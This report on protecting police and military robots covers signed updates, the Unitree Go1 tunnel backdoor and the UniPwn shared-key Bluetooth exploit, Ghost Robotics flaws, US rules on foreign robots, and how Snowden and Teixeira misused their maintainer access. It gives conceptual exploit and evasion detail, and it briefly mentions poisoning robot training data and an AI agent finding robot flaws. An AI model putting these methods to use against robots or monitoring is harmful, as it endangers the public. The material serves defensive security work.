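# Protecting police and military robots against leaks, stolen credentials and insider subversion

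## What must be protected in a police or military robot, and from whom

Police and military robots do work for officers or soldiers at a distance, such as looking inside a building, handling a bomb, carrying ammunition or, in some cases, firing a weapon. Each robot is also a networked computer whose behaviour depends on code, cryptographic keys and user accounts. Many people have access to some of these during the robot's life. An outsider who obtains them, or an employee who abuses them, may be able to watch through the robot's cameras, disable it or turn it against people.

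### Robots now in use

American bomb squads have used ground robots since the 1980s. The best-known recent model is Spot, a four-legged, 75-pound robot made by Boston Dynamics. More than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada had it by 2025, according to company figures in Governing's *Police 'Robot Dogs' Raise Concerns as More Departments Adopt Them*. Spot can run inspection rounds by itself, but in a standoff an operator watches live video, makes the decisions and steers it from a tablet. This work puts the robots within reach of the people police are looking for. In August 2026 a man in Portland, Oregon, damaged a drone and a robot that officers had sent into a home to find him (Police1, *Ore. suspect arrested after attacking K-9 with pipe*, 2026).

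Drones are far more common. About 1,500 US police and sheriff's departments flew them by late 2024, according to Axios' *How San Francisco police use AI-powered drones* (2025). In "drone as first responder" programmes, drones fly from rooftop launchpads to emergency calls. Software does much of the flying, and one operator is sometimes in charge of several drones. Over 1,000 US public safety agencies held the federal waivers for such programmes by February 2026, though some had yet to start, according to Techdirt's *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country* (2026).

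Ukraine has published the clearest numbers on military robots. Its ground robots completed 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to Defence Ministry figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Most missions delivered supplies or brought back wounded soldiers. Crews have also fitted some robots with turrets for assaults and operate them remotely. In November, Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* relayed Russian accounts of an attack by 28 armed ground robots.

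Software is beginning to take over the driving. In late August 2026, Ukrainian vehicles with an AI navigation module spent 17 hours on a route during a combat mission, according to the manufacturer, Tencore, in Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026). Tencore calls this a world first, though Katola (2026) notes in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* that it had earlier said only "maybe". Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* that another Ukrainian robot covered almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering, along a route that troops had scanned beforehand.

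The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons by their ability to choose whom to shoot, rather than their ability to drive themselves. A person elsewhere actively controls a remotely operated platform. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. If it is "operator-supervised", a person can still step in and stop it.

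What an attacker needs also depends on how much the robot does alone. An attacker would hijack a remotely driven robot through the radio link or the operator's login. For a self-driving robot, the better targets are the software and the map that the crew loads before departure. Militarnyi reports that Tencore is now working on robots that keep moving without operator input, communications or GPS. Jamming would affect such a robot less, but nobody could send it a corrected program or cancel a stolen password while it was out of contact.

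### One robot from design to retirement

Suppose a state police bomb squad buys a four-legged robot. The manufacturer's developers write its control software and keep the code in a shared repository. Suppliers deliver the camera, the radio and the motor controllers, each with its own firmware, the software stored in a device that runs its hardware. An integrator, who may work for the manufacturer or a separate contractor, joins the parts, loads the software and installs the first keys and passwords. When the robot arrives, a police technician sets up accounts and pairs the tablet. From then on, the manufacturer's update server supplies new software, operators drive the robot, and a commander decides when to send it out.

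A department may keep a robot for years. The Massachusetts State Police bought one of its two Spot robots in 2020 and still had it in 2025, Governing reports. In that time staff leave, suppliers change hands and researchers find flaws in old components. Retirement is easy to neglect, but a discarded robot's storage may still hold video from people's homes, building maps, network passwords and a key that the update server accepts. The department has to wipe the storage and also cancel the keys and accounts, because someone may have copied the credentials earlier.

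The table gives the typical powers of each person along the way. Actual access varies from one manufacturer and one force to another.

| Who | Could leak | Could steal | Could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Source code; flaws not yet fixed | Signing keys, if they sit on a development machine | The program itself |
| Component supplier | Sensor limits; radio design | Keys loaded into its chips | Firmware of a camera, radio or motor controller |
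| Integrator | Full parts list; test results | Factory keys and default passwords | Start-up settings; locks on diagnostic ports |
| Update server operator | Which robots exist and what software each runs | Access tokens for the whole fleet | Which robot gets which release, and when |
| Technician | Logs, maps, recorded video | Administrator passwords; a storage drive | Accounts, parts, installed software |
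| Operator | Live video; tactics | The control tablet and its login | The robot's movements during a mission |
| Commander | Plans; rules on the use of force | Access that subordinates hand over on request | The mission, and who takes part in it |

An insider's rank does not determine how many robots they can compromise. An operator can misuse the robot at hand, whereas a junior developer may be able to alter every robot the company has sold.

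### Four harms

A police or military robot must be protected against disclosure of its code or specifications, takeover with stolen credentials, sabotage by an insider, and misuse by someone entitled to command it. These threats overlap in practice, but a defence against one may be useless against another.

Disclosure can happen without a break-in. DroneXL (2026) reported that for about six months, anyone with the right web address could watch live video from five San Francisco police drones. The stream included thermal images, the aircraft's locations, and the names and email addresses of six pilots. Two outside researchers found it while examining the public web systems of Skydio, the manufacturer. The journalist Andy Greenberg told the public broadcaster KQED that they had recorded about 40 hours of footage by the time the link went dead. Neither account describes viewers steering the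 drones, but the pilots' names and email addresses could help an attacker trick one of them into giving up a password.

An outsider could take over a robot by logging in with a genuine credential. The worst kind to lose is an administrator credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder change a system and other people's access to it. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), an article from a security firm that sells this kind of testing, describes a robotic lawnmower model in which every unit had the same built-in credentials. Starting from one mower, the testers reached the manufacturer's message server, which still had its default administrator login. They listed 267 connected robots and confirmed that they could command any of them. The mower is a consumer product, so the result does not show how often police equipment has the same fault. But lawnmowers are not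 the only machines that share one server and one secret, and researchers have also found shared keys in robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. Where one police operator flies several drones, a stolen login might give access to all of them.

An insider is an employee, contractor, supplier or official who misuses authorised access or is forced to. Without stealing a password, a technician can load altered firmware, and a developer can leave a backdoor, which is a hidden or undocumented way to gain access or trigger behaviour. Someone can also leave a backdoor by accident, for example by forgetting to remove a test account. If a robot learns from examples, an insider can sabotage it without changing its code. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, a paper on general-purpose machines for homes and workplaces, that a malicious data collector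 could poison the training data.

Misuse by someone entitled to command the robot differs from the other threats because it passes every technical check. The login is genuine and the software is intact, but the order is wrong. Sinha and colleagues separate misuse of a robot's intended capabilities from attacks on its "technical stack" for much the same reason. People often disagree about whether misuse has occurred. In 2016 Dallas police used a robot to detonate explosives and kill a sniper who had shot dead five officers. According to Har and Lauer (2022), in *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'*, they were the first police to kill a suspect with a robot. San Francisco's supervisors voted 8–3 in 2022 to allow the same in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later. More recently, IBTimes UK's *LAPD Drone Flight Data Reveals Secret Spying On Anti-Trump And Anti-ICE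 Protests* accused Los Angeles police of using emergency-response drones to watch protesters.

Passwords cannot settle such disputes, and manufacturers have only modest influence over them. Boston Dynamics asks public safety customers to outline how they will use Spot before it ships one. "You can't really rely on the goodwill of a particular company," objected Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in the article Governing carried. Lipton wants laws and public oversight instead. The Pentagon's directive calls for anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the harm that "unauthorized parties" could do, and it binds commanders and operators through the law of war and the rules of engagement. The directive covers only weapon systems, so it excludes unarmed military robots and all police robots.

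### Signatures, secure boot and updates

The main defence against altered software is the digital signature, a number used to check who approved a file and whether anyone has changed it since.

1. The manufacturer generates two linked numbers. It keeps one secret, the signing key, and puts the other, the public key, in every robot.
2. To approve a release, it runs the software through a hash function, a calculation that reduces a file of any size to a short fingerprint. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different fingerprint.
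3. It combines the fingerprint with the signing key. The result is the signature, which travels with the software.
4. The robot's existing software computes the fingerprint afresh and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits.

In the RSA scheme, ignoring padding, the signature on a fingerprint *h* is *s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*, where *d* is the signing key. The robot holds the public numbers *n* and *e* and checks whether *s*^*e* mod *n* equals *h*. Anyone can run this check, but producing an *s* that passes requires *d*, and there is no publicly known way to compute *d* from *n* and *e* in a practical time if *n* is large enough.

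A checksum looks similar but gives no such protection. IOActive reports that the only safeguard on a powered exoskeleton's firmware was CRC16, a 16-bit checksum for catching transmission errors. CRC16 uses no secret, so an attacker who alters the file can recalculate it.

Secure boot checks signatures each time the robot starts, so that the robot runs only software signed with an approved key. The first program to run is a small one that the factory fixes permanently in a chip. It checks the signature on the loader, the loader checks the operating system, and the operating system checks the control software. If any check fails, the robot halts or starts from a safe copy. Every later check depends on the first, so an integrator who installs the wrong public key or leaves a diagnostic port open makes them all ineffective. Secure boot also may not detect an attacker who exploits a flaw in approved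 software while it is running, at least until the next restart.

Updates use the same infrastructure. A developer submits a change, a colleague reviews it, and a build server turns the code into a release. Someone with access to the signing key signs it. The update server offers it to the robots, and each robot's software checks the signature before installing anything. The software should also check the version number, because an old release with a known flaw still carries a valid signature. The window-cleaning robot that IOActive describes accepted any firmware, without checking a signature, over an unencrypted connection. If an update changes a US autonomous weapon's algorithms so much that the weapon falls outside its earlier approval, the Department of Defense also requires senior officials to review the weapon again before development and before fielding.

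A valid signature proves only that someone with the signing key approved the software. A thief with the key can sign anything, and so can a disloyal employee whose job is signing.

### Least privilege and other terms

The usual answer to that weakness is least privilege, which means giving each person and program only the access its task needs. On the bomb squad's robot, the operator's tablet could drive and show video but not install software. The technician could install signed releases but not sign them. The update server would deliver releases without holding the signing key, and developers would have no login to robots in service. Someone who stole or abused an account could then do less damage. These limits are inconvenient, and they can be dangerous if the only person with the right access is asleep when a robot fails during a siege. Small teams may also struggle to apply them, since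 the same officer can be both operator and technician. Least privilege also does little to restrict a commander, whose task requires broad powers.

Root access is full control of a computer, including the power to replace its software. A supply chain attack is tampering with a product or its components before the user receives them. Compartmentation divides secrets so that no one person can reach all of them. A two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part in a sensitive act, an idea that custodians of nuclear weapons have taken furthest. User activity monitoring is recording and reviewing what authorised people do on a system. It may deter insiders, but it often reveals damage only after it is done. A red team is a group hired to attack a system to test it. It can find flaws but cannot show that none remain. Formal verification aims to give a stronger assurance, through a computer-checked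 mathematical proof that software meets a stated specification.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and what a leak still gives away

If so many people see the code, it is prudent to assume that some of it will leak. The linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs drew this conclusion for military ciphers in 1883. Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can change a key quickly, but not a design that thousands of people have learned and that the enemy can capture. For a robot, the test might be whether an adversary with the full source code and one captured unit can command the others. They can if all the robots share a key, but giving each robot its own key should prevent this.

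Manufacturers have often relied instead on the hope that robots are too specialised for most attackers to understand. IOActive argues that AI has ended this protection. In tests published in March 2026, an AI agent under human guidance found 38 vulnerabilities, 16 of them critical, in three consumer robots. It was given the robots and their product names but no documentation. All three robots exposed critical functions without requiring credentials, so the result is weaker evidence about well-built machines. It still suggests that secrecy about a design protects a robot for less time than it used to.

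Keeping a robot's design secret still adds some security, and Kerckhoffs's principle is no reason to publish everything. From a leaked list of components and known bugs, an attacker can learn which flaws the manufacturer has not yet patched, and robots that seldom connect to the update server stay exposed longest. Leaked design documents may also describe countermeasures, such as what a robot does when it loses its signal. An attacker who knows that a jammed robot stops, or goes home by a fixed route, can jam it and wait for it to do so.

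The limits of a robot's sensors also need protection. Militarnyi explains that Tencore's navigation system judges an obstacle by its size and nature, without identifying the object, and relies on a thermal camera at night. These details are public and probably harmless. The exact obstacle size at which the robot gives up would be more useful to an enemy, who could build a barrier to match. A force can replace a leaked key on every robot that an update can reach, but the leaked size stays correct until a workshop replaces the camera.

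## Unitree robots: the maker's remote access and shared keys

Unitree, founded in Hangzhou, China, in 2016, sells four-legged and humanoid robots cheaply enough for hobbyists, universities and some police forces to buy them. Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly found ways to take over its robots. In the two best-known cases, a single secret gave access to many robots, so the design failed the test that Kerckhoffs's principle suggests.

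### The Go1's hidden remote access

The Go1 is a robot dog that sold for less than $4,000 in the United States. In spring 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that it came with an undocumented remote-access service. When the robot detected an internet connection, it opened a tunnel to CloudSail, a product of another Chinese company, Zhexi Technology. The robot starts this connection from inside its owner's network, so firewalls, which mainly block connections that start outside, usually let it through. CloudSail has legitimate uses in maintenance, but Unitree had not told Go1 owners that it was there.

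Anyone with the single management key for the tunnels could reach any connected robot, steer it and look through its cameras, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs*. The live video required no login, and Unitree shipped the robot's onboard computer with a publicly known default password. An intruder who used that password could take full control of the robot and attack other machines on the owner's network. Changing the password was a poor remedy because some of the robot's own scripts relied on the old one, according to heise's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover*.

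Makris and Finisterre counted 1,919 devices that had connected to the service, of which only two were still active. Few robots were therefore at risk when they looked, but more could have been in earlier years. Some of the robots belonged to American universities, including MIT and Princeton. Heise reports that a researcher warned about the service on X in December 2023. Unitree withdrew the key more than a year later.

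It is unclear whether Unitree meant to spy on its customers. The two researchers found an unfinished payment page, which suggests the company may have planned to sell remote access as a service. They also wondered if the page was an excuse, left in case someone noticed the tunnel. Makris told Axios, in *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, that the tunnel could simply be "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming". John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, called it "an intentional and dangerous breach of our national security" and said the committee was investigating.

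Unitree replied that hackers had "illegally obtained the management key" and used it to change data and programs on users' machines. It said it had shut the service down, that many robots have a similar feature, and that newer models used a more secure version. In defending itself against the charge of spying, Unitree conceded that one key was enough to alter software on customers' robots and that it had lost control of that key. Far larger organisations, including Microsoft, have also had keys stolen, so a design that is safe only while nobody steals the key is weak even if the manufacturer is honest.

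The Go1 service fits the definition of a backdoor whichever account of Unitree's motives is right. *CVE-2025-2894*, an entry in the vulnerability database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes it as a backdoor that the manufacturer and anyone with the key can use. INCIBE rates its severity as medium, 6.6 out of 10, whereas Axios called it critical.

### UniPwn and the key that every robot shared

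In September 2025 Makris and Finisterre disclosed a more serious flaw, which they named UniPwn. It gave an attacker within Bluetooth range root access to the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. As far as IEEE Spectrum knew, it was the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid (*Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, 2025).

The flaw was in the procedure for connecting a new robot to Wi-Fi. The owner's phone sends the encrypted network details over Bluetooth, and the robot treats anyone who can encrypt a message correctly as an authorised user. But Unitree had written the keys into the software, and Makris had already published them in July. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025), a separate study of the Go2, found that the key was identical in every unit and was also in the phone app, which anyone could download and take apart. The flaw was much worse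 because the robot did not check the setup data properly and could run part of it as a program with root access.

A shared key increases both the chance of a leak and the damage from one. In an invented example, a force owns 1,000 robots, and an attacker has a 0.1% chance of extracting the key from each robot, independently of the others. With separate keys, the attacker gains access to one robot on average (1,000 × 0.001). With a shared key, the attacker has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of extracting it from at least one robot, which gives access to all 1,000, so the expected loss is about 632 robots. Unitree's robots were more exposed than this because an attacker could get the key from the app without touching a robot.

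The shared key also meant that robots could infect each other. Software planted on one robot could include the key and use the robot's Bluetooth radio to find other Unitree robots nearby, take them over and install itself on them, with no person involved. Keeping the robots off the internet would not prevent this. The infection could spread easily if a police force stored its robots in one room. Makris said an attacker could also block new firmware, which would stop the manufacturer's repair from reaching the infected robots.

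In 2025 this was a warning about what an attacker could do with the flaw. Makris and Finisterre's published demonstration only restarted a robot. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) quotes an earlier review that had found no major, publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid.

Mayoral-Vilches, whose company Alias Robotics works in robot security, took apart a G1 and found some sophisticated defences, including two layers of encryption around its configuration files, but Unitree had undermined these by using fixed keys. The G1 also sent detailed data about its state to outside servers without telling the owner. IEEE Spectrum places the servers in China and says the data could include sound and images, a claim the study makes less cautiously. Better protection against outsiders would not stop this, because the robot is designed to send the data to the manufacturer.

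Unitree handled the UniPwn report badly. The researchers first wrote to the company in May 2025, and it stopped answering in July. Nine days after they went public, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Mayoral-Vilches advised owners in the meantime to turn off Bluetooth and use an isolated Wi-Fi network, but said that truly securing the robot requires hacking it.

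### Disclosures and repairs in 2026

Unitree opened a security response centre in November 2025, and researchers have found it easier to deal with since. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes two more routes to root access on the Go2, which Laflamme found with a colleague. One let anyone on the robot's network run a program on it. It affected firmware 1.1.7 to 1.1.9, and 1.1.11 on the EDU version for education and development. The other involved tampering with stored actions in the phone app, and affected versions 1.1.7 to 1.1.11.

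Unitree released version 1.1.13 in February 2026 to deal with these flaws. Laflamme expects the first flaw to remain in the EDU version because of that product's purpose. Its buyers presumably want to program the robot freely, and that openness also helps intruders.

The vulnerability report also leaked. Laflamme had given Unitree a private link to the technical details in autumn 2025. A researcher at a Chinese security lab then posted the link on X, months before the February patch. The post came down quickly, and Laflamme believes it was an honest mistake, but he never learned how the link had left the company. For a police or military robot, reports of unpatched vulnerabilities would need as much protection as the source code.

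In August 2026 Laflamme disclosed two flaws in the G1 EDU, affecting firmware up to 1.5.2. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) describes an attack over the local network that depended partly on a fixed key that any program on the robot could read. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) describes a way to gain root access over Bluetooth.

The robots targeted in the Bluetooth attack no longer relied on one key for everything. An attacker needed the particular robot's key material, which Unitree's cloud service supplied. The service checked that the requester had a Unitree account but not that they owned the robot, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). Separate keys therefore gave little protection, since any customer could request the key material for someone else's robot. Laflamme also showed the attack passing from one robot to another, though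 only with two G1s in a single room.

Unitree added the missing ownership check in July, before the disclosure. On 1 September it released firmware 1.5.5.0, which reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not tested it, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). In October another critical flaw became public, in Go2 firmware 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) lists no known attacks that use it. Going by the version numbers, a Go2 with the February update should not be affected.

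### Police and military users

The clearest case of police use is in Britain, where Nottinghamshire Police had begun testing a Go2 by September 2025. The force was considering it for armed sieges, hostage negotiations and building searches, according to BeyondMachines, a security news site. Makris said he had tried to warn the force before publishing UniPwn and got no answer. There is no public evidence that anyone attacked the force's robot, but a suspect in a siege might well be within Bluetooth range of it.

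There is less evidence about armies. BeyondMachines states that China's People's Liberation Army has deployed Unitree robots, but gives no details. Azizi Search's *Unitree Robotics* cites a May 2024 Financial Times report on the Chinese army testing a robot dog with a gun. It also cites a 2022 South China Morning Post report in which Unitree distanced itself from a Russian report that showed a rocket launcher mounted on a robot dog. These reports suggest that armies have at least experimented with robots of this type. They do not establish which firmware the machines ran, or whether the armies had replaced Unitree's software.

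On an armed version, an intruder with root access might be able to fire the weapon if the trigger is connected to the computer that handles walking and Wi-Fi. If the trigger has a separate controller with its own keys, the intruder would need another flaw to shoot, but could still walk the robot into a crowd or point it at the wrong people. Unarmed robots can also injure people. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, calculates that a 50-kilogram robot moving at 3 metres per second carries 225 joules, about as much as a 15-kilogram weight dropped from 1.5 metres.

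### The same problem in an American robot

The Vision 60 is a rugged robot dog from Philadelphia-based Ghost Robotics. Armed forces and security teams use it, and the US Air Force used one in a simulated mission in 2023. If Unitree's flaws came only from Chinese manufacturing or Chinese law, the Vision 60 should not have similar ones.

INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) describes three flaws in version 0.27.2. The robot, which could connect over Wi-Fi or a mobile network, did not encrypt its control link or check who was sending commands, so an attacker could impersonate the operator's tablet and take full control. Its physical ports accepted any device plugged into them. Finally, the phone app contained encrypted login credentials, and an attacker who recovered them could control the robot. Every copy of an app normally contains the same data, so this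 resembles Unitree's mistake of using shared keys.

INCIBE's second advisory of that name (2026), from July, concerns version 5.5.0 of the app. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without a login, watch the cameras, steer the robot, and trigger or release its controls, including the emergency stop. An attacker could also join a session unnoticed, or cut off the real operator and prevent them from regaining control. INCIBE reported no fix in either advisory.

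These flaws may not exist in every Vision 60 in military service. An army might use a different radio, add its own encryption or run other software. To exploit the 2026 flaws, an attacker must first get onto the local network, and INCIBE lists no known exploitation. Even so, the American-made Vision 60, one of the few robot dogs with a documented military role, lacked a basic login on its controls.

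Sabouri's comparison of commercial robot dogs supports the same conclusion. Sabouri found default passwords in Xiaomi's CyberDog, a Chinese product, and the open control link in the Vision 60. Boston Dynamics' Spot was rated much better because each Spot has its own keys and accepts only signed firmware. Sabouri concludes that the weaknesses come mostly from manufacturers' failure to apply well-known methods, not from a lack of new ones. However, the comparison relies on public documents, and those for Spot come from Boston Dynamics, so its good rating rests partly on the company's own claims. Published flaws are also an unreliable measure of which brand is safest. Mayoral-Vilches explains that researchers concentrate on Unitree because they can afford its robots.

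### The US rule on foreign-made robots

On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises most electronic devices for sale in the United States, added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of security risks. Devices on the list cannot get new authorisations. The FCC's public notice (2026) defines the robots by where they are produced and names no robot manufacturer, although some coverage treats the measure as a ban on Chinese robots. A national security review had concluded that foreign-made robots could help hostile states watch Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots". The Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, can exempt a device or class of devices it finds safe.

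Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* says that a manufacturer's nationality makes no difference, so an American company that builds robots in China faces the same test as Unitree. The law firm says a finished product needs 65% domestic content, measured by component cost, and that the threshold is due to rise to 75% in 2029. Household robots above a certain weight are covered, along with humanoids and robot dogs used for inspection, according to Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026). Sidley adds that the government's evidence included a 2026 flaw that exposed camera feeds and maps from thousands of household robots.

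The rule applies only to new models. According to the FCC's fact sheet (2026), owners may keep their robots, shops may continue selling models that the FCC had already approved, and the rule does not restrict what federal agencies buy. But a defence bill that the House passed in July would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries, according to Cleary Trade Watch (2026).

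Banning robots by country of origin addresses one danger that better engineering cannot. The company that signs a robot's updates can change how the robot behaves at any time. If the government where that company is based can compel it to cooperate, a police force has no technical way to rule out a hostile update or the misuse of data that the robot sends back to the company. The American concern about Unitree is therefore reasonable on this point, whatever the truth about the Go1 tunnel.

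But the rule would not have prevented the Vision 60's flaws if the robot meets the domestic content test, and it does nothing about the Unitree robots already in use. Component cost is also a poor measure of who controls a robot, since a cheap foreign radio with its own firmware could easily fit within the 35% of that cost that may come from abroad. The rule also excludes well-protected robots from allied countries unless the Department of War approves them. And a government may distrust even a domestic supplier, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows.

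The restriction could leave some robots less secure. The FCC text quoted in Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* allows authorised devices to receive software updates, including security patches, until at least 1 January 2029. Unless the FCC extends that date, a department that keeps a foreign robot for five years, as Massachusetts has kept its first Spot, might not get security patches for it towards the end of that period.

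### Matching each flaw with a remedy

Most of the flaws in these robots have known remedies, though each remedy has a weakness of its own.

| Flaw | Remedy | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One setup key for all units | A separate key for each robot | A cloud service gives the key to the wrong person |
| Hidden remote access | Access off by default; the owner turns it on for a repair and can see its use | The owner forgets to turn it off |
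| Default password | A random password for each robot | Staff share it or write it on the case |
| Control link without a login | Robot and tablet check each other's identity | Someone steals a paired tablet |
| Intruder installs altered software | Signed updates and secure boot | A thief or insider uses the real signing key |
| Mistakes that the maker missed | Independent testing before purchase and after major updates | Testers miss some too, or the maker is slow to repair them |

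Even when each robot has its own key, a single theft could expose them all if the manufacturer calculates the keys from serial numbers and one master secret. The master secret would let a thief calculate every key, although a key extracted from one robot would not. It is safer for each robot to generate its own key pair and keep the private key inside a chip. The manufacturer then needs to sign only the public key and holds none of the robots' private keys.

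The system must also limit what each key can do. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that each Shark robot vacuum had its own digital certificate, but that a researcher found one vacuum's certificate could be used to send commands to others in the same cloud region. The researcher tested this on two vacuums. During a day of observation, around 674,000 more sent replies associated with the command feature, though this does not mean that anyone had hacked them. Shark's manufacturer corrected the permissions on its servers in July 2026, and owners did not have to install anything.

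Some manufacturers already sell robots with several of these protections. According to Boston Dynamics' *Stretch Security* (2025), every Stretch warehouse robot has a different random password and separate roles for administrators and operators. The company's *Spot and Site Hub Security White Paper* (2024) describes secure boot and signed updates for Spot. However, the system does not check extensions that customers add to the Site Hub, a server that works with the robots, in the same way, though it does encrypt them on disk. Boston Dynamics also keeps the signing keys, so a police department that buys Spot has to trust the company much as a Unitree customer has to trust Unitree.

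Remote access is harder to give up than a shared key. A bomb squad may want the manufacturer's engineers to diagnose a fault quickly, and a force with robots in several towns may not have a technician in each. If remote access is off by default, the owner can still turn it on when they decide to accept the risk. On an armed robot, it would also be sensible to disconnect the weapon before anyone outside the force logs in.

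Independent testers found nearly all the flaws described here, often on robots they had bought themselves. Few outsiders can buy expensive military machines, so the customer would have to commission the tests and make sure that repairs follow. In December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, published a database with 255 records of flaws specific to robots. There was confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of them, just under half, compared with 90% for flaws in AI software. A police force could write the right to test and a deadline for repairs into the purchase contract.

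## Snowden, Teixeira and a Navy contractor: insiders who maintained the systems

A police force can test a robot before buying it, but for years afterwards it has to trust the people who maintain it. Maintainers create accounts, move files, install patches and repair faults. They seldom need to read the data on the computers they look after, but they often can, because an account with enough access to repair a system usually has enough to copy or break it. The best-documented cases of maintainers misusing their access come from intelligence agencies and the armed forces. None of the cases below involved a robot, but the jobs closely resemble those of the technician, the integrator and the update server operator.

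### How Edward Snowden copied the NSA's files

In 2012 Edward Snowden worked for Dell as a contract systems administrator at the Hawaii site of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing secret documents he had copied. The fullest official account of his methods is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016).

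None of those methods required advanced computer skills. According to the committee, the mass downloading began on 12 July 2012. Snowden used two ordinary download tools, which the NSA kept on its classified networks for administrators, and wrote short scripts to fetch numbered pages one after another. He then used his administrator privileges to search colleagues' personal network drives. The committee says he also asked several colleagues for their credentials to reach files his own account could not open, and that one of them later lost their security clearance and resigned. In 2014, Snowden denied stealing passwords or tricking his co-workers.

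The NSA logged everything that users did on standard desktop computers while connected to the network, and Snowden knew this. In August 2012 he requested a desktop machine that only ran a virtual computer, a setup that was common at the site and needed no special approval. The committee says this opened a loophole, but censors blacked out the details. His copying set off no alarm for abnormal traffic, because his job included moving large amounts of data between servers. A fellow administrator noticed that his personal drive was unusually full and asked why, and Snowden named a task that fitted his duties.

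Any alarm triggered by unusual behaviour would have the same weakness in a robot fleet. A technician who backs up every robot's storage once a week produces much the same network traffic whether the copy goes to the evidence server or onto a drive the technician takes away.

Background checks did not stop Snowden either. In 2010 the CIA refused him access because of an entry in a shared clearance database, but the NSA had checked the database before the entry appeared and did not learn of it at the time. A reinvestigation completed in 2011 never contacted his former CIA supervisors, and its only character references were his mother and his girlfriend. In March 2013 he moved to an analyst's job at another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, which gave him access to more documents. He drove 20 minutes back to his old desk after hours to remove them. Booz Allen reported him to the NSA's security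 office on 5 June, the day the first news story appeared.

Much of the rest of the committee's account is disputed. Its staff did not interview Snowden or his colleagues, and relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with the colleagues. The committee says he removed more than 1.5 million documents, although the House Intelligence Committee (2016) called this figure an estimate in a press release. Barton Gellman, one of four journalists to whom Snowden gave documents, wrote in a rebuttal for The Century Foundation that intelligence chiefs could only guess at the number. He also cited army and school records to show that the committee was wrong to accuse Snowden of lying about his discharge and his diploma. Gellman had read only the committee's summary, and acknowledged his own part in the disclosures. When the full report came out three months later, Snowden and other critics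 rejected its conclusions too, The Intercept (2016) reported. But these objections mostly concern Snowden's character and the scale of the theft, and Gellman did not contest the finding that Snowden had used an administrator's access to search other people's drives.

### The warnings about Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira maintained computers for the 102nd Intelligence Wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He had a top secret clearance because the networks he supported carried top secret material. In 2022 and 2023 he shared some of it, including intelligence on the war in Ukraine, with other users of the chat service Discord. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, when he was 21. He pleaded guilty in 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

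Teixeira's colleagues had seen warning signs. According to memos that prosecutors filed in court, someone in the unit saw him take notes on classified intelligence in September 2022 and put them in his pocket. In October, after he asked unusually specific questions at a briefing, superiors told him to stop his "deep dives" into intelligence. In January 2023 a colleague again saw him viewing material unrelated to his job.

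The Air Force Inspector General concluded that members of the unit "failed to take proper action after becoming aware of his intelligence-seeking activities" (Stars and Stripes, 2023). Some of those who knew most had deliberately withheld the details from security officials, partly because they feared the officials would overreact. The Inspector General judged that a full report from any one of them could have shortened the leak by several months. He found no evidence that supervisors knew about the disclosures themselves. He also criticised the unit's practice of giving IT staff weekly intelligence briefings to show them why their work mattered. The briefings contained more secrets than the staff needed and made it harder to tell when someone was asking too much.

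The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, and removed the wing's commander, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023). It also took the wing's intelligence group off its mission and gave the work to other organisations. A police force that suspended its only robot team might have nobody else to do the work.

The people who worked beside Teixeira had already noticed his suspicious behavior, so better software wasn't needed to detect it. Robot technicians often work in small teams where everyone knows each other, and a force needs a way for them to report concerns without feeling that they are ending a colleague's career.

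### Sabotage of the Navy's submarine-tracking computers

A leaker usually leaves the system working, so the theft can stay hidden for months. People tend to notice sabotage when something breaks, but by then it may have hurt someone.

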